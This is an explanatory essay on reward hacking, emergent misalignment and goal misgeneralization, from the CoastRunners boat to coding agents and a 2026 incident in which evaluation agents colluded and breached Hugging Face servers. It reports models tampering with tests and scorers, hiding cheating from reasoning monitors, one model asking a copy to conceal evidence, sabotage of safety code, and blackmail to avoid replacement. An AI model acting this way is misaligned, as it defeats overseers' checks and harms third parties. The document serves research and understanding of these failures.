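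Brown gave that talk after o1, when it was easy to see which lesson had mattered, but he had made the same argument publicly when he joined OpenAI in July 2023. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 5,200 with search and 3,000 without it, and that a general version of this method might produce far better language models, even if each answer cost a thousand times as much. On the usual rating scale, a gap of 2,200 points means the weaker player would win about once in 300,000 games.

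In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the trade-off between computation in training and computation during play. He used AlphaZero-style programs that played Hex, a game simpler than Go. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength. Irpan later regretted not following up on this paper.

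When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scorer raised it to 93%. OpenAI also reported that accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Brown's lesson from poker also held for language models, with a written chain of thought replacing the calculations he had programmed.

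More computation helps only if the model can use it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 rose from 9.3% to only 13.4% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. If a wrong answer is the most common one, sampling more answers makes it more likely to be chosen. R1 could build on its earlier attempts within a single answer, and it scored 79.8% with one try. On 366 problems from other 2024 competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It still sometimes persisted with a wrong approach, and taking the most common of several answers raised its AIME score to 86.7%.

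Whether thinking longer works better than using a larger model depends on the problem. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared the two on competition mathematics, using the same total computation for each. When the smaller model already had some chance of solving a problem, thinking longer could help it outperform a model 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, which the smaller model almost never solved, using the larger model worked better.

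## Reward hacking, from boat races to coding agents

AlphaGo's developers could optimize as hard as their hardware allowed, because the rules of Go determine who wins. Few tasks have such a reliable reward. When an agent earned high rewards in ways its designers had not intended, deep RL practitioners called it reward hacking or specification gaming. They knew of many cases, and the one they cited most often was a boat race.

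### The boat and the list

CoastRunners was one of the games in Universe. Players try to finish a boat race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced and put the game in an internal benchmark. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each turn to arrive just as they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could by finishing the course normally, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way.

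Points for targets are an example of reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards along the way so that the agent does not have to find the goal by luck. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to show how shaping can change which policy is best. Designers can avoid this with potential-based rewards. Leaving out the discount factor, they give each position s a potential Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and pay

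Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′. A boat that advances 100 metres earns 100 points and loses them again if it goes back, so any loop earns exactly zero. In CoastRunners the targets paid out again on every lap, which made circling the best policy for the reward the agent had.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Christiano, Schulman and three others, had explained six months earlier why such cases would keep occurring. One of its examples is a cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If a designer notices that offices get cleaner when the robot uses more bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. The last case illustrates Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

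*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. A larger system has more bugs, and an agent with more strategies has more ways to exploit them. The paper also warned that an agent that found an easy source of reward would have no incentive to stop using it.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of specification gaming examples, which had grown to about 60 by 2020. It includes the robot arm that tipped over its block and the hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The list is good evidence that flaws occur in every kind of reward, but it can't show how often agents exploit them, because nobody submits runs in which the agent did what its designers wanted.

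### What exactly practitioners expected

Optimizing an imperfect reward more strongly is expected to make the policy more likely to find behaviour that scores well but does the task badly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper proves that if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, such a change always exists, except in trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

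In an invented example, a programming agent earns a reward when its code passes the tests, but one kind of incorrect program also passes them.

| Policy | Real solutions | Wrong programs that pass | Failures | Proxy reward (tests passed) | True reward (problems solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| After the change | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

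Better tests make such changes harder to find, but a single wrong program that passes is enough to make one possible.

The theorem leaves open whether training will find the flaw. DeepMind tested this on small grid worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), whose first author was Leike. Each world had a visible reward for training and a hidden score that measured what the designers wanted. With some tuning, two standard deep RL agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score wherever the two differed. The researchers had expected this because neither agent had a mechanism for handling the difference.

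### Cheating on programming tasks

Programming became the main way to check this expectation because developers train language models on code and reward them when automatic tests pass. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reports that the model sometimes hard-coded the values needed to pass the tests, and sometimes edited the tests to match its code. It usually did this after several failed attempts at a general solution. Anthropic attributed the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 hard-coded answers about two thirds less often.

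METR found similar behaviour when it tested early versions of OpenAI's o3. According to OpenAI's April 2025 system card, METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of all attempts, but the rate varied between tasks. In 5 of 24 attempts to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded almost no time.

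METR's longer study, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), found that o3 had cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broad set of software tasks and in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, which asked for a faster training program, o3 cheated every time. METR suggested that the research tasks produced more cheating because the agent could see the code that scored it. If so, a single cheating rate for a model means little, because it depends heavily on how much the model can find out about the scorer.

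*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a small independent check, done in a week on a safety course. A language model judged that o3 cheated in all ten of its runs at the training task. Clearer instructions did not reduce that number, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced it to three in ten.

Another small comparison, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, gave five models situations adapted from METR and others. o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to, and o1-preview came second. Both were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, so practitioners would have predicted this result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer, more capable Claude Opus 4. More capable models do not necessarily cheat more, because developers look for cheating and train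 against it.

A year later, reward hacking had become a serious problem for measurement. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy the task ruled out. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

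Suppose a model attempts a long task four times, with one honest success, one honest failure and two cheats. Its success rate is 25% if the cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 75% if they count as successes. How evaluators count cheats can therefore change METR's 50% time horizon substantially.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
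| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The usual rule may also underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly even when it cheated.

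### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a "flag" as proof. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

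OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that the agents could not solve and would not abandon. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organization, conducted a separate investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that within hours the agents had a general method for producing the flags without solving the tasks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of them then spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn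 how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning. Other reasons included finding a particular solution and gaining access to shared computers.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver, though it also describes their efforts to figure out how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

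METR based its judgment about motives on about 1,300 transcripts, which the investigators had to analyze largely with AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could examine. OpenAI had little reason to make the conduct of the agents under investigation look more calculating than it was, so the agreement on cheating is fairly strong evidence.

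OpenAI's account of the incident includes an animation of the CoastRunners boat as an early example of the same problem. The company found that complex forms of cheating became more frequent during one of the training runs for the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to the agents' later behavior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had predicted something similar for complex agents in complex environments.

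The boat's policy found the lagoon by trial and error in the game that supplied its reward, whereas the ExploitGym agents were taking a test, and they read a paper and formed a theory of how the test was scored. A pretrained model's knowledge reduces the trial and error it needs to find real solutions, but it also helps the model find ways to cheat, including on tests it has never taken.

### Agents that can describe their own cheating

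The boat's network received only images and points, so it could not learn that people would call its behaviour cheating. A language model can learn this from text about exams, fraud and auditors. After o3 had cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no each time. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and then argued that the goal was still to find a solution. Some agents read the others' messages, called the activity unethical and refused to take part.

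In 2016, OpenAI suggested three ways to prevent failures like the one in CoastRunners. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race; it could learn from people's ratings of its behaviour; or it could train on many similar games and acquire a "common sense" idea of what such games reward. A modern language model gets something like all three from pretraining on human text, RLHF and training on a wide range of tasks. It can therefore usually identify what the user wants, but it still cheats on some tasks. The suggestions would help an agent learn the goal. However, reward training can strengthen a behaviour whether or not the model can recognise it as wrong.

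A language model's written reasoning also gives developers a way to catch cheating, which they did not have with the boat. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another for two kinds of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60% of cases when it saw only the actions, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The researchers then penalized the monitored model for reasoning about cheating. It learned to leave cheating out of its written reasoning but continued to cheat.

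For this reason, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct partly reassuring. OpenAI avoids training against the model's reasoning, and its monitoring had detected the incidents it shared with METR. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This concern has some basis, because in one incident the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

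### From cheating to sabotage

Game-playing agents had given no sign that learning to exploit one reward would change an agent's behavior elsewhere. The boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon had no other tasks in which its behavior could change. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws also made it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

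In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect. They took a pretrained model and told it about some ways to cheat on programming tests, through either additional training documents or hints in the prompt. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before any test could run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. Throughout training, they also tested the model in situations unrelated to passing tests.

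Other kinds of misconduct increased when the model learned to cheat. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions and pretended to share its developers' aims. In one test the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misconduct in agent tasks remained.

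The researchers reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat in almost every attempt, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

The usual explanation is that a network learns during pretraining to link cheating with lying and doing harm, because people who cheat in human writing also tend to do those things. Rewarding a forbidden shortcut strengthens whatever in the network makes the shortcut likely, which may include a general tendency to act like a dishonest person. If the prompt permits the shortcut, an honest person might take it too, so the reward does not necessarily strengthen dishonesty.

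Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this, with invented numbers. Suppose the network treats itself as one of two characters, a dishonest one with a probability of 5% and an honest one with 95%. The dishonest character takes the shortcut half the time. The honest one takes it 1% of the time when it is forbidden, and half the time when it is allowed. After one instance of the shortcut, the probability of the dishonest character is

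forbidden: (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

permitted: (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 5%

The behaviour is the same in both cases, but it is evidence of bad character only in the first. Gradient updates do not literally follow this rule, so the calculation illustrates the explanation but is not evidence for it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs would fail, and their prompt hinted at ways to cheat. They measured misconduct with a set of simulated conversations and two longer scenarios. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, it can frame a colleague for a financial offence and gain influence.

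Misconduct rose clearly in runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never did. When the prompt permitted cheating, the model cheated but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to. The experiment reproduces both of Anthropic's main findings on a different model. But Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. The protection depends on the model or the setting in a way nobody has yet identified.

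*Shallow Beliefs* also tested the explanation by trying to give the model the permission before reinforcement learning began. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair flaws, and trained the model on them. The model accepted the idea by every behavioural measure. It defended reward hacking in debates, applied the idea to related questions and approved of its own cheating. If believing that cheating is acceptable were enough to stop the spread, the spread should not have occurred in these models.

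The models trained with the documents behaved worse. Their four runs ended with combined misconduct scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while five ordinary runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of all four scoring above all five would be 1 in 126. The result also held when the researchers left out the blackmail scenario, on which the documents alone had made the model somewhat worse.

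Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed the permission. When they used documents to link reward hacking with ethical positions previously unconnected to it, models that learned to cheat adopted those positions. Training documents could therefore create a new association but failed to override an old one, at least with one model and this amount of text. This result contradicts the simple version of the explanation, in which the model's opinion of cheating decides what it learns. A permission in the prompt is present at every update, while an earlier belief may have little influence on which parts of the network the updates strengthen.

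The finding also means that a model's statements about cheating give developers poor evidence of how later training will change it. Whether the wider misconduct reflects lasting goals or a set of habits that certain situations trigger is a separate question.

### Was the reward to blame?

Some researchers have argued that the field drew the wrong lesson from the boat. They attribute its behaviour to the instability of online learning, in which a policy learns from data it collects itself, and think it had little to do with reward as such. A policy that happens to enter the lagoon collects more data there, and soon it has little experience of anything else. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, is much less prone to this.

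Experiments support this argument. In 2023, Anqi Li and colleagues trained offline agents with rewards that were zero everywhere or the negative of the true rewards, and many of the agents still performed well. Offline methods usually discourage actions missing from the data, so the agents stayed close to the recorded behaviour even when the rewards favoured something else. An agent trained this way on recordings of human boat races would probably have finished the course.

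However, the argument does not explain CoastRunners. Circling earned more points than finishing, so a perfectly stable learner that maximized the score would also have circled. An unstable training run would more likely have produced erratic play than carefully timed turns. The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* also failed after learning the visible reward well.

Overoptimization occurs in language models even without online learning, both with best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights, and with training on a fixed set of human comparisons. Reward hacking can also lead to wider misconduct without online learning. Jose and Stastny cite work in which models became broadly misaligned after training on recorded examples of reward hacking.

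Online learning affects which flaws a policy finds. In some of Jose and Stastny's runs, the policy never found a trick that worked, and the same reward did no visible harm. Limiting how far a policy can move from human behaviour, as the KL penalty does in RLHF, reduces the danger. But developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning to find solutions that are rare or absent in human data, and a policy with enough freedom to find those can also find the tricks.

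Jose and Stastny ran the most direct test, which is to keep the online learning and remove the flaws. They closed every known loophole in a version of their programming environment and trained models there with the same algorithm. These models did not learn to cheat, and their misconduct stayed low.

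## Whether reward training produces agents with goals

An agent trained on a flawless reward can still learn the wrong goal. Many people in deep RL expected a system trained on reward to end up pursuing either the reward itself or something that had correlated with it during training. They also expected a capable system to look for means that serve almost any goal, such as preventing people from switching it off, since an agent can't achieve anything once it is off.

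This expectation contains three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. The first, persistence, is that a model keeps working towards a result when it meets obstacles. The second, stable goals, is that it works towards the same result in many different situations. The third, harm, is that this result conflicts with what people want. The first two can be true without the third. For example, a chess program is persistent and always plays to win without endangering anyone.

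### The coin at the end of the level

OpenAI researchers introduced the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test whether agents could play levels they had never seen. A program generates each level, with the character starting at the far left and a coin at the far right. Hitting any obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward. With enough levels to practise on, agents learned to play almost perfectly.

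CoinRun rewarded agents for reaching a coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so an agent that headed for the coin would have received the same reward as one that just ran right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels with PPO and then moved the coin. The agents still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, because the agents' skills carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not. It differs from reward hacking because the CoinRun agents missed their reward, whereas the boat in CoastRunners collected the reward its designers had written.

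An agent that ignores the coin still picks it up quite often, since the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and its agent then collected coins wherever they were. The levels had always varied in layout and obstacles, but that had not helped. Agents needed variation that separated the coin from the end of the level, and designers can supply that only if they have noticed that the two coincide.

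In a maze game where a mouse searches for cheese, agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner kept going there when it was elsewhere. Moving the cheese around a small area near the corner during training did not fix this, and agents relied on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow line, so training did not determine whether the agent should pursue the colour or the shape. When Langosco and colleagues offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

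A game with keys and chests provided the closest example of the worry that agents will pursue means that serve many goals. Only opening chests earned a reward, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent had learned to pursue keys as if they were an end in themselves, and it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although half would have been enough.

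Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether behaviour counts as pursuit of a goal. Let τ be a record of what the agent did in the new environment. The agent may have been pursuing some reward R, or it may have been a "device", which follows a rule without aiming at anything. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the true reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), where p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

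Here η(R) is how plausible each possible reward R is before we observe the agent's behaviour. If an agent reaches the right-hand end in hundreds of unfamiliar levels, the goal of moving right predicts this well, while most rules without a goal would produce it only by coincidence. By this standard, a goal is a good summary of behaviour, and the network need not represent it. In the CoinRun agent, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a particular location.

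### Does an agent pursue reward itself?

The CoinRun agents pursued a proxy for the intended goal, but an older worry was that a capable agent would pursue reward itself. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a reinforcement learning agent as having one constant goal, to maximize future reward. He thought an agent that understood the world well enough would probably discover that it could take over its reward signal, a behavior known as wireheading.

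Alex Turner rejected this picture in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He had previously held the usual view, even after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. In a policy gradient, reward only sets how strongly an update reinforces the behaviour that earned it, and the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are mostly about trash and bins, so the update mostly strengthens those. It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had some. Turner asks why anyone would expect the robot to learn to seek reward any more than a robot working in a blue room would learn to seek blue walls.

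Turner argues that selecting for high reward does not particularly favour agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the right-hand end of a level. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care more about food and love. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the agent explores everything. Turner points out that such an algorithm would send a person across the world for cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough.

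Even if Turner is right, an agent with no interest in reward might still seek power. He expects a robot that cares about trash to leave the reward button alone, because pressing it would change what the robot cares about. Quintin Pope, who had helped him develop the idea, remarked that the robot would probably still want control of the button so that nobody else could change its goals.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's argument applied only to model-free algorithms. A model-free method such as PPO strengthens actions that have worked, while a model-based method predicts the consequences of actions and chooses between them, as AlphaZero does when it searches. Given enough search, errors in AlphaZero's value network stop affecting its choices, and it plays for whatever the rules reward. Go programs of this type gave up territory when they were ahead to make victory safer, because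 they were rewarded for winning regardless of the margin. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's optimization comes from its learned evaluations rather than from a search over the reward. In 2023 he added a note that his essay was about model-free policy gradients.

Branwen made the stronger argument about AlphaZero, since a program that sacrifices territory for a safer win is no longer pursuing territory as a stand-in for winning. Turner's analysis of the policy-gradient update does apply to language models, because developers mostly train them with policy gradients. But a model trained this way can still plan in its written reasoning, and the training algorithm does not determine what it plans for.

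A researcher who was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021 has explained why so many people expected reward maximizers. The most admired systems of the mid-2010s, DQN and AlphaGo, choose actions by comparing estimates of future reward. People reasonably assumed that more powerful systems would work the same way, but developers then chose a different kind of algorithm for language models.

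Turner later found a mistake of his own, which also came from thinking about the wrong kind of system. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before an agent has a concept of reward. That is reasonable for a robot that starts from random weights. But a language model is pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that seek it, so reward training has something to strengthen. Turner wrote that he had not understood language models deeply in 2022 and had been most comfortable thinking about robots. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reward training won't produce it spontaneously.

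Reward hacking does not settle whether language models pursue reward, though some critics take it as proof that they do. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test would do so whether its goal was reward or just passing tests. Even a model that writes about reward in its reasoning may be repeating what it has read about AI. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude increasingly serious opportunities to game its training, ending with a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude rewrote the function in 8 of about 33,000 trials. A better test would make a model choose, in many different settings, between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

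### Language models as simulators

During this debate, the most impressive systems had trained mainly on text, with little or no reward. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, a researcher who writes as Janus proposed that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator. In this view, the model has learned how text tends to continue and can use this to produce characters with all sorts of goals, but none of those characters is the network itself.

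A hypothetical chess example shows how a network trained to predict differs from an agent trained to win. Suppose that in a certain position, amateur players lose their queen 30% of the time. A network that predicts amateur games receives a penalty of −log p for each move, where p is the probability it gave that move. It does best on average by giving the blunder a probability of 30%, for an average penalty of 0.61. If it gave the blunder only 1%, as a strong player might, the average penalty would be 1.39. Training to predict therefore makes the network play as badly as the people in its data, while training to win pushes the probability of the blunder towards zero. If the prompt says that a grandmaster is playing, the same predictive network should predict better moves.

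In Breakout or CoinRun, the policy and the agent are the same thing, but a language model acting as a simulator is separate from the characters it writes. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Such a model can write a story in which a detective and a murderer work against each other without itself having a goal that depends on who wins. Both characters disappear when the scene ends, and nothing in the model's training would have led it to prevent that. Pretraining also gave it no reason to influence future prompts, because its output did not affect the text it was given next.

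In the 2010s, people who worried about AI had concentrated on agents with a single fixed goal, partly because reinforcement learning seemed to be the way to general intelligence. GPT-3 made that focus look outdated, because it was closer to general intelligence than any game-playing agent and nobody could say what its goal was. Janus still thought such models could be dangerous, since a simulated character can make real plans and its output can have real effects. But the danger would depend on which character the prompt produced, and a new prompt could replace that character.

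The simulator view described networks trained only to predict, so it did not settle what reward training would do. It has remained useful, since a version of it is the usual explanation of emergent misalignment, in which rewarding a forbidden shortcut strengthens a dishonest character.

### When reward training returned

OpenAI's o1 and o3 revived the older worry that reward training produces agents with goals. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay written about three months after o1 was announced, argues that training a model to imitate people does little to encourage planning or abilities beyond human level. Rewarding it for solving hard problems encourages both, because planning and strategic behaviour help to solve them. Such rewards also make the model's written reasoning less trustworthy, because they favour any text that leads to a correct answer, whether or not it reflects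 how the model reached that answer.

Readers disagreed with parts of this. One argued that a weaker text generator that reasons at length in words is easier to oversee than a stronger one that does the same work invisibly. The same reader asked why RLHF, which also trains on reward, would be any safer. The reply was that RLHF mostly shapes how a model uses abilities it already has. Another reader pointed out that o1 and o3 were trained to answer questions correctly, not to achieve things in the world, but that people would turn such models into agents anyway to get work done.

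The essay predicts that reward training will make models more persistent and strategic. The readers' objections are mostly about whether anyone could notice and correct this in time.

### How persistent and how consistent are they?

Measuring persistence is difficult because a model may fail at a task through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

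goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks it is given. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. To estimate how tall a tower the model could build, the researchers first tested how accurately it estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with errors of that size. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres. If a model could reach 16.2 centimetres by measuring carefully but reaches only 15.6, it gains 0.6 of a possible 1.2 centimetres over a random pair, for a score of 0.5.

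Most of the eight models scored below 1, even though there were never more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

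The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, including one in which a tower kept falling and the model could give up or rebuild. Everitt and colleagues therefore think goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. But their results provide little evidence about reward training, because they left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses, and tested only goals stated in the prompt. A model that had learned to keep its answers short, and pursued that goal instead of the stated one, would have scored badly.

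Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency. They asked whether a model that fails keeps failing in the same way, as one would expect if it pursued the wrong goal, or differently each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance measures how much single attempts differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose two programming models each fail 30% of ten tests on average. One always fails the same three, so its variance and incoherence are both zero. The other fails each test 30% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, its variance is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and its incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30, or 70%.

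The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

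Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only loosely. A model that can never pass a certain test has zero incoherence, but it fails because it lacks an ability, not because it has a wrong goal. An agent that cheats in a different way each time has inconsistent results even though it is pursuing a single aim. The experiment is good evidence that long reasoning makes results less predictable, but weaker evidence about what the models were aiming at.

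Judging goals from behaviour is also difficult because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a capable system with a bad goal may behave well when doing so is useful to it, for instance to avoid modification. Good conduct therefore becomes weaker evidence of good goals as models improve, and the paper proposes examining a model's internal representations as well.

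### Leike's change of mind

Jan Leike worked on learned rewards and on the gridworlds in which agents did badly on the hidden score, and later joined Anthropic to work on alignment. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that nobody could have been sure in advance that models would stay aligned as reward training grew. A well-known fear was that they would become agents, learn unintended instrumental goals and begin to deceive people.

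The first heavily reward-trained models seemed to confirm this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tests, o1 often deceived in evaluations, and o3 lied a lot. Most models of that period would blackmail people to prevent their own replacement. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, and Anthropic removed most of this deception before release. Leike grew nervous enough to write an internal memo about it in early 2025, which he now says "didn't age well".

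He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In an audit, one language model tries to get a target model to misbehave in an assigned scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target could prevent by harming people. Another model then judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period.

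Anthropic's remedy for agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail cases, was also simple. It added examples for supervised training, prompts for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate was "essentially 0". This is evidence against the idea that reward training inevitably produces a drive to survive, because a modest amount of extra data removed the most obvious symptom of such a drive even as reward training increased.

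Leike takes seriously the possibility that the models behaved well only because they recognized the tests. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice that it was being evaluated. The final model noticed less often and misbehaved less, so he thinks the effect of recognizing tests is small compared with the overall progress. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

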